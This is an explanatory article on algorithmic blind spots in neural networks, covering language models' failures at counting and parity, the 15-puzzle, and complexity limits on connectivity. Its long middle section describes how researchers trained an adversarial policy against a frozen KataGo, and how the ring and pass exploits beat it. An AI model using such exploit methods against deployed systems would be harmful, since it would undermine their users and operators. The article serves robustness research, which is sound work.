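# Algorithmic blind spots in neural networks: counting, cycles and long-range connectivity

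## What an algorithmic blind spot is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on examples. Neural networks now play Go far better than any person. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, which he had found with Anthropic's language model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and a separate machine check in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) finished with no errors. Yet networks also fail on tasks that a ten-line program performs perfectly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found that KataGo, a superhuman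 Go program, lost more than 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 can write fluid-dynamics simulations, but *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports that it answered incorrectly when asked whether the string 11000 contains an odd or an even number of ones.

An algorithmic blind spot is a class of inputs, describable by a simple rule, on which an otherwise strong network fails systematically. Random errors can occur on any input and often disappear on a second attempt, but one can predict which inputs fall in a blind spot. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, produced a small, clear example by training a language model from scratch on a million solutions of the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled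 boards. But on a board one move from the solution, it played a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move, and it failed in much the same way on a board that was already solved. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability above 97%. Random scrambling produces a board within 20 moves of the solution about once in three million tries, so the training examples contained almost none.

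An algorithmic blind spot also differs from missing knowledge. A model that gives the wrong date for a treaty lacks a fact, and supplying that fact corrects the answer. When a model miscounts a list, the prompt already contains all the information needed to answer correctly.

A network can have a blind spot for inputs that nobody has tampered with. Adversarial examples for image classifiers, by contrast, are pictures that an attacker has altered with pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. The opponent that beat KataGo only places stones and passes, like any other player. Sato draws the same contrast between adversarial examples and short strings, which are natural inputs that could turn up in ordinary use. That argument applies only partly to Go, because the positions that defeat KataGo are legal and fully visible but seldom arise in normal play.

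A single wrong answer does not establish a class of failures, however. Sato's measure, the zero-error horizon, is the largest problem size up to which a model gets every instance right. When GPT-5.2 answered directly and without tools, its horizon was 4 digits for odd-or-even questions and 10 characters for deciding whether brackets balance. For multiplication it was 126, because the model got 127 × 82 wrong. The horizon is a good way to find where to look for a blind spot, but it doesn't measure how many larger instances fail or show whether the failures have anything in common.

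Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, classify failures differently, into those that stem from a model's architecture, those confined to one domain, and those that appear as unstable answers when the wording changes slightly. A blind spot could belong to any of these categories, since its definition specifies the inputs but not the cause.

### Four small tasks

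Counting means reporting how many items an input contains, such as four for the list [the, quick, brown, fox]. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven chat models lists of 3 to 15 items. On lists of common words, the models' accuracy ranged from about 30% to 89%. The mistakes followed patterns. For example, one version of Alibaba's Qwen model tended to replace an odd length with a nearby even number, so in one set of tests it was right on every list of ten items but on only 5% of the lists of eleven.

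Parity is whether a count is odd or even. The string 11000 has two ones, so its parity is even. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual program for computing parity, which keeps a single bit that starts at 0 and flips whenever the next digit is a 1. As the program reads 11000, the bit becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Small errors matter more for parity than for counting, because an estimate of 51 for a true count of 50 is close but gives the wrong parity.

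The other two tasks concern graphs. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and edges that join some pairs of them. The connectivity task is to decide whether a path of edges leads from one given node to another. If the edges are A–B, B–C and D–E, there is a path from A to C but not from A to D. A program can decide this by marking A, then repeatedly marking the neighbours of marked nodes until there are no new ones to mark, and then checking whether the target is marked.

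Cycle detection is the task of determining whether a graph contains a path that returns to its starting node without using an edge twice. The edges A–B, B–C and C–A form a cycle, but replacing C–A with C–D removes it. A program can detect cycles by adding the edges one by one and recording which nodes are already connected. If a new edge joins two nodes that are already connected, it closes a cycle.

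Both graph tasks have versions in pictures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) asked six leading models to count the closed loops in a tangle of rope. No model got any of the five pictures right, and neither did three AI agents that could write and run their own image-analysis code. Three people got all five right. The six models gave 2 correct answers out of 30 when asked how many separate pieces a drawn graph has. The pictures imitate photographs, with shadows and rough textures, so the scores mix trouble making out the lines with trouble following them. A ten-line program that works on a clean list of edges would not work on these pictures either. Models do much better at simply counting objects in pictures. On *HoloCount* (2026), another set of image tests, their accuracy on simple counts often exceeds 85%, though they undercount crowded scenes.

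### One ring or two

Twenty nodes, numbered in random order, can be joined into either a single ring of 20 or two separate rings of 10. Both graphs have 20 edges, and every node has two neighbours, so no simple count can tell them apart.

Suppose an observer stands on a node and can see four steps along the edges in each direction. On the ring of 20, the observer sees nine nodes in a line, the starting node and four on either side. On a ring of 10, the observer also sees nine nodes in a line, and the tenth is just out of sight on the far side. Wherever the observer stands, the two views are identical except for the arbitrary node numbers.

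A fifth step distinguishes the two rings. On the ring of 10, both ends of the line reach the same tenth node, and the line closes. On the ring of 20, they reach two different nodes, and the observer sees a line of eleven nodes.

The difference between the graphs is therefore global, meaning that no small region contains it. Twenty observers who each report "a line of nine" learn nothing by comparing their reports. They could pool the node numbers and piece the lines together, but they would then be solving the original connectivity problem. Larger rings need a longer view, so one ring of 2,000 nodes and two rings of 1,000 still look the same from every node at 499 steps. A program with the full list of edges can tell the graphs apart by starting at any node, walking along the ring and counting its steps until it returns.

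Computer scientists call this the one-versus-two-cycles problem. As *Deterministic Massively Parallel Connectivity* (2021) explains, it is trivial for a machine that can store the whole graph. It is harder when many machines each hold a small part of the graph and exchange messages in rounds. According to a widely believed conjecture, the number of rounds must then grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of nodes.

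When the number of rounds grows logarithmically, it grows much more slowly than it would by walking one step at a time, because each round doubles a node's reach. Each node first stores the name of the node one step along the ring. In the next round, it looks up the name stored at that node, which is the name of the node two steps along. The following rounds reach four steps, then eight. Ten rounds give a reach of 512 steps, enough to tell the ring of 2,000 from the two rings of 1,000. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) uses the same pair of graphs to argue that a language model's network needs more layers as the paths in a graph get longer.

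### How information moves through a network

A network computes in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. The designer chooses the number of layers before training, so a hard input gets no more steps in a forward pass than an easy one.

Go programs and many vision systems use convolutional networks, in which each layer computes the values at a point from the values at nearby points in the previous layer. With the common three-by-three window, information moves one point per layer. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, so information takes 18 layers to travel from one edge to the other.

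Tracing a shape can take even longer. If a network works out which stones belong together by passing a mark from each stone to the next, it needs one layer per stone, and a winding chain can be much longer than the board is wide. David Wu, who created KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview, that the program became much stronger after he added a mechanism that gathers information from the whole board within a single layer. This is only a partial remedy, because a total or average over the board helps in judging who is ahead but does not by itself record which stones are connected.

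Language models use another design, the transformer. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers (a vector) whose length is the network's width. A layer has two parts, as Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues describe in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (2025). The first is attention, which compares each token with all the others and collects a weighted sum:

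z_i = Σ_j a_ij · V x_j

Here x_j is the vector of token j, V is a matrix of trained weights, and the a_ij are positive numbers that add up to 1 and set how much token i takes from each token j. The layer adds z_i to token i's existing vector. In the second part, a small network processes each token separately. Real transformers run several attention calculations in parallel in each layer. In those that generate text, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

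In this design, information from the first token can reach the last within one layer, however far apart they are. The main limits are how much information each token's vector can hold and the number of layers, which stays fixed as the input gets longer.

### Scale, and the gap between computing and learning

Scale means the number of parameters (another name for weights), the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the KataGo network they attacked took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on a single graphics processor. The computation used in answering is separate, and a user can increase it without changing any weights. For example, a language model can write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers, and a Go program can examine more positions before it moves.

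Larger networks can generally compute more. A network's expressive power is what it could compute with the best possible weights. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a transformer with only two layers of attention can tell one ring from two, provided that its width grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Their construction packs all the edges into a single token, and the small per-token network then computes the answer. The proof assumes that this small network can compute any function. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

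*Patterning* (2026) illustrates the gap with an experiment on brackets. In a correctly nested string such as (()), the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right. The training set contained correctly nested strings and strings with unequal totals. A network can sort these perfectly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals. Comparing totals takes less work, but it fails on strings such as )(, which has equal totals but is not correctly nested.

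No string like )( appeared in training, so both rules would get the same training score. The paper examines 30 networks that an earlier team trained this way, chosen to include examples of both rules. Comparing the totals is a shortcut, a learned rule that gives the right answer on common inputs but is not the correct algorithm.

### Go: the rules, search and self-play

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group then comes off the board. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

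Identifying a group is thus a connectivity task, and working out how close it is to capture is partly a counting task. A conventional program does both by starting at one stone, marking outward through the stones connected to it, and counting the empty points next to them. The count can decide a game, because when two groups have trapped each other, the one with fewer liberties is usually captured first.

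An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both and would lose the stone played in the first. An eye is false when the stones around it are not all connected, so the opponent can capture some of them and break in. In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives the usual rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it.

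The rule fails for a cyclic group, a connected group of stones that forms a large ring around other stones. Eyes that look false in such a group can work as real ones, because the stones beside them are also connected around the ring. This can't be seen from the eye's immediate neighbourhood, just as the length of a ring can't be seen from within four steps of a node.

KataGo's network takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy assigns a probability to each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, then builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. It walks down from the current position and, on the program's own turns, picks the move c with the highest score:

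average value of c + α · policy(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

S is the number of positions in the tree from the current point down, S(c) is the number from move c down, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the policy rates highly but that have hardly been explored. On the opponent's turns, the procedure picks the move that looks worst for the program. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the procedure includes the result in the averages of all the positions above. After a set number of walks, the program generally plays the move that it has explored most.

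Go programmers measure this effort in visits, the number of positions examined before a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. But the search averages the network's evaluations, and averaging will not correct the mistake if the network misjudges a group in every position the search reaches.

The same search supplies the training data. KataGo plays against itself, and training adjusts the policy towards the moves that the search preferred and the value towards the actual winner. A better network improves the search, which then produces better examples for the next round of training. The network in those experiments had learned from about 57 million games. Nearly all its experience therefore comes from games against itself, and Wu says that cyclic groups are very rare in them. Adding positions with cyclic groups to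 the training data has helped, but new ring attacks still beat the retrained program in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024).

### Four explanations

One explanation for algorithmic blind spots is that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot carry out a computation whose number of steps grows with the size of the input. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves this for transformers and connectivity, assuming common but unproved conjectures. A second explanation is that training settles on a shortcut that works in common cases and fails in rare ones. A third, which applies to language models, is that the error occurs in the readout, the last step that turns internal values into an answer. The evidence is that Ait Hou and colleagues could recover the true count from inside the network in 85% to 96% of the cases where the model had answered wrongly. A fourth is that the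 failures are a limit of answering in a single forward pass, and disappear once a model works through the problem in written steps or runs a program.

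## Superhuman Go programs that misjudge rings of stones

Each of the four explanations has to account for KataGo's losses to the ring attack, which exploits the best-documented blind spot in any strong network. Researchers have thousands of recorded games and an opponent that produces the failure almost every time, and human players can reproduce it themselves.

### Training an opponent against a fixed program

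Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained a second network, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could submit a position and sample the moves KataGo was likely to play there. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) point out in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that anyone can do the same with a public Go program.

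The adversary also uses tree search, but it simulates KataGo's replies instead of assuming the best ones. When it is KataGo's turn in the search, the adversary picks a move at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's own policy. On its own turns, it uses the same formula as KataGo, except that its averages leave out unfinished positions in which KataGo is to move. The search therefore finds moves that work against KataGo in particular, including moves that a sensible opponent would refute at once.

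This model of KataGo is exact only when KataGo plays directly from its policy, without searching. When KataGo searches, it finds replies that the model doesn't predict, so the adversary underestimates it. A more faithful version runs a KataGo search inside the adversary's search at each of KataGo's turns, but simulating 100 of KataGo's visits this way adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves. Wang and colleagues used the simpler model in training and in most of the matches.

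The adversary first trained against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold (50% at first, later 75%), the researchers switched it to a stronger version. Once it reached the strongest network, they increased KataGo's search step by step, up to 131,072 visits. The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, and a forward pass through it takes about a fiftieth of the computation.

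In the final version of the paper, the adversary's training comes to 2,223 days on a single graphics processor, about 14% of the estimate for KataGo. The adversary played roughly a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but many of them took a lot of computation because KataGo was searching deeply. An earlier snapshot, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Finding the weakness therefore took far less computation than training KataGo, though it was still well beyond a hobbyist's budget.

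### The pass attack

The team's first adversary exploits a different weakness. It secures one corner of the board, places a few stones in the large area that KataGo controls, and passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game, and the adversary wins when the score is counted.

Two people finishing this game would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily. The computer rules in these matches don't allow such an agreement. They remove only stones that an algorithm can prove dead, and they award an empty area to a player only if it borders none of the opponent's stones. So a few surviving stones are enough to make most of KataGo's territory count for neither player.

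Against KataGo without search, this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. KataGo won only 3 games in a sample of 250, although its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move.

This attack works only under computer rules, so some Go players doubted that it was a real exploit. They were partly right, but passing was still a blunder by the standard KataGo was trained to meet. KataGo receives the rules as an input, and it had trained on close variants of these rules at least as often as on any others. The researchers had also switched off the options that make it pass the way people do.

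The pass attack is still less important than the ring attack, because it is easy to stop. It fails when KataGo uses 32 or more visits. Wang and colleagues also added a few lines of code that forbade KataGo to pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory, and the pass adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author, had told early critics in an online discussion that the team was working on attacks that did not depend on technicalities in the rules. When the team repeated the training against the patched program, the new adversary learned to attack rings.

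### A game lost to a ring

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move, and the adversary played White. White's opening was so poor that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. A strong human player would also have had a large advantage by then.

At move 20, White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement this group was dead, meaning that Black could capture it whenever necessary. Elsewhere White played mostly near the edges, so KataGo, playing Black, took over the centre. From move 74, White started to use the "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, White slowly surrounded the black stones in the upper left, and during the fighting those stones joined into a ring around the small white group.

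The ring now had white stones both inside and outside it. Its only liberties were the empty points along its inner and outer edges, which White could fill one at a time. Up to move 189, Black had simple ways to save the ring, which the expert thought a person with a few months' experience might find, but KataGo played none of them. After that, the ring could not escape, and Black had no chance to recover in the remaining 109 moves.

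In games like this one, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates for the same games are less extreme and change much more slowly, although its network is much smaller. The adversary had trained on a great many of these positions, which were almost absent from KataGo's training.

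The adversary's result depends almost entirely on whether it captures the ring. In the sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, most of its wins and most of its losses against KataGo are by more than 100 points. The expert also looked at ten losses and found that in every one, the adversary had got KataGo to build a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it played elsewhere and let the ring escape. One reason was that it modeled KataGo as playing without search, and so predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended.

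After about 220 million steps of training, the adversary was winning against KataGo without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. This hardly ever worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mainly on rings, and towards 500 million it began to set traps that became inescapable several moves before the capture. It started to beat KataGo consistently at higher levels of search only at that stage.

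### Win rates and the effect of search

The table gives the final adversary's results against KataGo without the patch. The adversary itself used 600 visits a move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player, and at 4,096 visits it is superhuman. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so few people would play at that setting. The patch against passing makes little difference to the ring attack, which won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

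The two lowest figures are rough, because 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%. The downward trend is real, however. To examine it, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and went back to its last chance to win in each. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

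Those positions came from an older adversary trained against at most 256 visits. The final adversary sets deeper traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. Each extra move makes the capture harder for the search to find. The team also picked five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it search each one for a billion visits, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

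The falling win rate also makes search look more protective than it is, since part of the fall comes from the adversary's crude model of its opponent. The adversary lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, but had held a winning position in 5 of them. When the researchers replayed those five positions with the more faithful model, the adversary found the right move in every one. In two of them, simulating ten of KataGo's visits was enough. A full match with the better model would probably have produced a higher win rate, but nobody has spent the computation to play one at a million visits.

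### One stone closes the ring

These games contain many odd features besides rings, such as weak openings and stones left to die, and any of them might have confused the network. To isolate the effect of the rings, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with a complete ring in one position and a gap in the ring in the other. The difference did not affect any group's liberties or safety, or the best next moves, and it changed the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

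The team then compared the network's internal values for the two positions. These were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (maps that hold one value for each point of the board) differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in three different pairs of positions. As a control, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring already had a gap, and those channels showed nothing unusual. The paper acknowledges that the misjudgement may begin in an earlier layer, but the comparison ties it to the closing of the ring. Results on smaller boards agree with this, since the adversary wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points, the same boards on which it builds rings.

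KataGo's network misjudges rings of stones even though it receives liberty counts as an input. A conventional routine computes these counts because Go programs occasionally overlook that a very large group is about to run out of liberties. David Wu suspects that the network counts the same liberties several times as information travels around the ring.

### Amateurs beat the program, and novices beat the adversary

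Kellin Pelrine, a team member whom the Financial Times described as one level below the top amateur ranking, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He then played without computer help. According to the project's page *Human games*, he beat KataGo when it was using 100,000 visits and a newly released network that should have been at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against. He also beat Leela Zero, a separately developed program, at the same number of visits.

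In his longest series, he won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo, then the strongest program available on the online Go server KGS. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won games in which he gave the program a handicap of three, five and nine extra stones, placed on the board before play began. With a nine-stone handicap, a top human player would win practically every game against any opponent.

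In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the strongest professional in the world, became the first to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap in his favour (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He won the deciding game on the same terms to take the series 2–1 (信報財經新聞, 2026, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*). The best player in normal Go needed a two-stone start, while an amateur who knew the ring attack could give KataGo nine stones and still win. This comparison is rough because the versions of KataGo and the playing conditions were different.

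Pelrine's method follows the adversary's. He first plays a small group that the program will surround, then surrounds the program's ring from outside, and makes the capture certain before the program responds to the threat. He also has to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The method doesn't depend on a memorised sequence of moves or an exact arrangement of stones, so the failure covers a class of positions that a person can describe in a sentence and produce on purpose.

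The adversary beats KataGo by exploiting one weakness and plays badly in every other respect. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the earlier pass adversary by more than 250 points each time. The team also put the ring adversary on KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games against the public and was ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level. Its search modelled these human opponents as KataGo, which must have made it lose some games. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the adversary also does poorly against other versions of KataGo.

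### Whether the fault is KataGo's alone

The weakness could simply be a bug in KataGo. The adversary won only 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both independently built programs. At first glance, ring attacks seem to pose little threat to either program.

*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo played at full strength, with up to 40,000 visits a move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF OpenGo. At 80,000 visits, an earlier and weaker ELF network had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. A player of the adversary's overall strength should never win a game at this level. Wang calculated that anyone who won 3.5% of games against the world's number one would rank among the top 250 players. The adversary achieved this win rate without training against either engine, and its search predicted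 KataGo's moves instead of theirs.

An experienced Go player, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, gives a plausible reason for the low win rates. The adversary had memorised particular sequences that get KataGo to form a ring, and other engines don't always follow them. When it did win, the exploit was much the same. Pelrine's results fit this explanation, since a person can adjust to the opponent's moves. He won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, which is a small sample but a much higher rate than 6.1%.

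A more direct test is to give an engine a position in which the ring already exists. One commentator ran such positions by hand through Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged them, as KataGo does. A video of test positions shows similar errors by Golaxy and FineArt, two strong Chinese programs. An engine that misjudges a prepared position might still avoid reaching it in a real game, so these tests alone don't prove that an attacker would win. But Gleave and colleagues point to games in which people used the ring attack to beat FineArt and another program, Sai.

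Their article also cites a DeepMind team that beat a version of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo and similar engines follow, and describes this as a second, distinct exploit. A reader on LessWrong asked how anyone could know that the two exploits were distinct, since the DeepMind paper gives so little detail about how its attack worked. The DeepMind result is weaker support because it shows that another team could beat a program of this type, but not that rings were involved.

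Other engines share these misjudgements, so a bug in KataGo's code cannot explain them. *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt all use convolutional networks. Those the team studied also learn by self-play, so either the network's design or its training could produce the same fault in all of them.

Go engines share at least one other weakness involving distant parts of the board. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and each side has only one sensible move at every step. The chase can last for dozens of moves, and its result depends on which stones are already on the far side. Ladders are often the first tactic beginners learn, but many engines misread them, even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo handles them well because Wu added a conventional program that reads ladders and passes the result to the network.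 He could do that because the problem was well known. By contrast, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited KataGo's weakness with rings before their adversary did, although KataGo had been public since 2019.

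## First view: a network of fixed depth cannot do the computation

The Go engines that misjudge rings pass every position through the same number of layers, whether a ring has 12 stones or 60. If tracing a long ring takes more steps than the network has layers, training cannot make the network do it in one forward pass, and the blind spot is caused by the architecture. Computer scientists have made this kind of argument about connectivity since the 1960s.

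### Connected figures and the perceptron

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied one of the earliest neural networks. A perceptron looks at a picture through a set of units, each of which examines part of the picture and outputs 0 or 1. It multiplies the outputs by weights, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. For a figure X, the perceptron answers "yes" if

α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ

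Here φ₁ to φₙ are the outputs of the units, α₁ to αₙ are the weights, and θ is the threshold. Minsky and Papert asked whether a perceptron could decide if a figure is connected, that is, all in one piece. They proved that this is impossible if each unit receives input from only a small region, and the proof uses just four figures.

Three long horizontal bars, one above another, and two short vertical strokes are enough to build such figures. At each end of the bars, one stroke joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. The bars must be much longer than the region any unit takes input from.

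| Left stroke joins the middle bar to | Right stroke joins the middle bar to | Result | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | top | a ring and a loose bar | no |
| bottom | top | one winding line | yes |
| top | bottom | one winding line | yes |
| bottom | bottom | a ring and a loose bar | no |

No unit takes input from both ends of a figure, so the perceptron's total splits into a left part, a right part and a middle part. The middle part is the same for all four figures. The first figure is not connected, so its total must not exceed the threshold. Moving either the left or the right stroke down alone connects the figure, so each move must raise the corresponding part by enough to push the total over the threshold.

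Moving both strokes raises each part by the same amount as before, because the units at one end cannot detect a change at the other. The total is therefore even higher, and the perceptron wrongly accepts the fourth figure as connected. For example, if the first figure scores 1 below the threshold and each move adds 3, the fourth scores 5 above it.

This argument holds for every choice of weights, so a better training method would not help. It also holds for units of any fixed size, since one can always draw longer bars.

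Rings make the problem hard. In *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, Doroudi points to a less famous theorem in the same book: a perceptron can detect connectedness if the picture is guaranteed to have no holes. A formula from topology explains why. In a picture made of small squares, the number of filled squares, minus adjacent filled pairs, plus filled two-by-two blocks, equals the number of pieces minus the number of holes. Units that each cover only a two-by-two block can supply all three counts. Without holes, the result is the number of pieces, but each ring's hole lowers it by one. All four figures above give 1, either as two pieces minus one hole or as one piece with no hole.

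Minsky and Papert also considered units that each take input from a limited number of points, which can be far apart. Units with three points each can decide whether a figure is convex, because any figure that isn't convex contains two points with a point between them that lies outside it. No fixed number of points per unit is enough to decide whether a figure is connected. On a picture of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges join up, some units would need input from many hundreds of points each, so they would hardly count as local.

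However, the theorem is about how a perceptron must grow as the picture gets larger. DeLiang Wang notes in *On Connectedness* (2000) that a perceptron for a picture of fixed size could have one unit for every possible connected figure. This solution is useless in practice because the number of such figures grows exponentially with picture size. He also notes that no general theorem covers multilayer perceptrons, although Minsky and Papert claimed in 1988 that they did no better on connectedness.

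His own solution is a network that runs over time. Each filled point of the picture drives an oscillator linked to its four neighbours. Oscillators in the same piece soon pulse together, while a shared inhibitor pushes separate pieces out of step, so the number of pulses per cycle equals the number of pieces. On a 30-by-30 grid, the network found one piece in a drawing of a cup and three in the written word "cup". A signal in this network can keep travelling until it has covered a whole piece, which a fixed stack of layers does not allow.

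### Parity and attention

Minsky and Papert's theorem does not apply to transformers because attention can connect any two tokens within one layer. The first strong limits on transformers concerned parity, where changing any single digit changes the answer. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved one result for a simplified kind of attention and another for the kind that real models use.

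In the simplified kind, called hard attention, each attention calculation copies from only the token with the highest score. Hahn showed that one can fix a small fraction of the digits so that they attract the first layer's attention, then do the same for each later layer. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining digits, and the limit doesn't grow with the string's length. In a long enough string, at least one remaining digit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that digit changes the parity but not the network's answer, so the network must get one of the two strings wrong.

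Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over all tokens. With n tokens, each gets a weight of roughly 1/n, so flipping one digit changes the final values by an amount proportional to 1/n. The network's outputs for an odd string and an even string that differs by one digit therefore get closer as strings get longer. This limits the network's confidence, but the network can still be right every time if its probabilities fall just on the correct side of one half. Hahn explains that proving an equally strong limit on accuracy under soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

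No such limit exists for parity. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a two-layer transformer that computes parity correctly for strings of any length. Its first layer averages the digits, which gives the number of ones, k, divided by the length. It then compares each position's index with k and marks only position k. For the string 11000, k is 2, so it marks the second position. The second layer checks whether the marked position is even or odd.

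The signal is as weak as Hahn predicted. For an input of 100 tokens, the network gives the correct answer a probability of at most about 50.005%. Chiang and Cholak then fixed this weakness with layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a token's values and can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Their first design needed the length of the string to number the positions. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed that requirement with a three-layer design whose weights and position numbers are the same for all lengths.

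Two layers are enough in principle to compute parity, and large language models have dozens, so depth cannot explain why GPT-5.2 gave the wrong parity for 11000. Training is a separate obstacle, since Chiang and Cholak found that it did not produce their two-layer solution.

### Threshold circuits and the class TC0

The case that the limit comes from the network's design is stronger for connectivity. It rests on a comparison between transformers and circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its input bits are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and its size is the total number of gates.

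TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by threshold circuits whose depth is the same for every input length and whose size grows at most polynomially with that length. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if the number of bits in each value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. This precision is enough for a token to point to any position in the input, but not enough to store a long input in one vector.

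The proof uses the fact that a transformer layer consists of sums, comparisons and small calculations on each token, all of which threshold circuits can do within a fixed depth. A fixed number of layers therefore gives a circuit whose depth doesn't grow with the input's length. The theorem also requires that one simple procedure can generate the circuits for all input lengths, which rules out unrealistic circuits with the answers built in.

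Parity is in TC0. For a string of five digits, five gates can test whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to five. A final gate adds the results of the odd-numbered tests and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. For 11000 this gives 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 + 0 = 0, so the count is even. Counting is in TC0 for the same reason, so the theorem rules out neither task.

Connectivity is probably outside TC0. It belongs to L, the class of problems that a program can solve with very little memory, roughly enough to store a few positions in the input. It is also among the hardest problems in L, because every other problem in the class can be translated into asking whether two nodes are connected. If threshold circuits of fixed depth could solve connectivity, they could solve everything in L. Most complexity theorists think this is very unlikely, but nobody has proved it impossible.

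A proof may be a long way off. Nobody has even shown that any problem in NEXP lies outside non-uniform TC0, the version of TC0 in which each input length may have its own unrelated circuit. NEXP includes problems whose solutions take exponential time just to check. The claim that a fixed-depth transformer cannot decide connectivity is therefore unproven, though it is about as secure as many assumptions in computer science.

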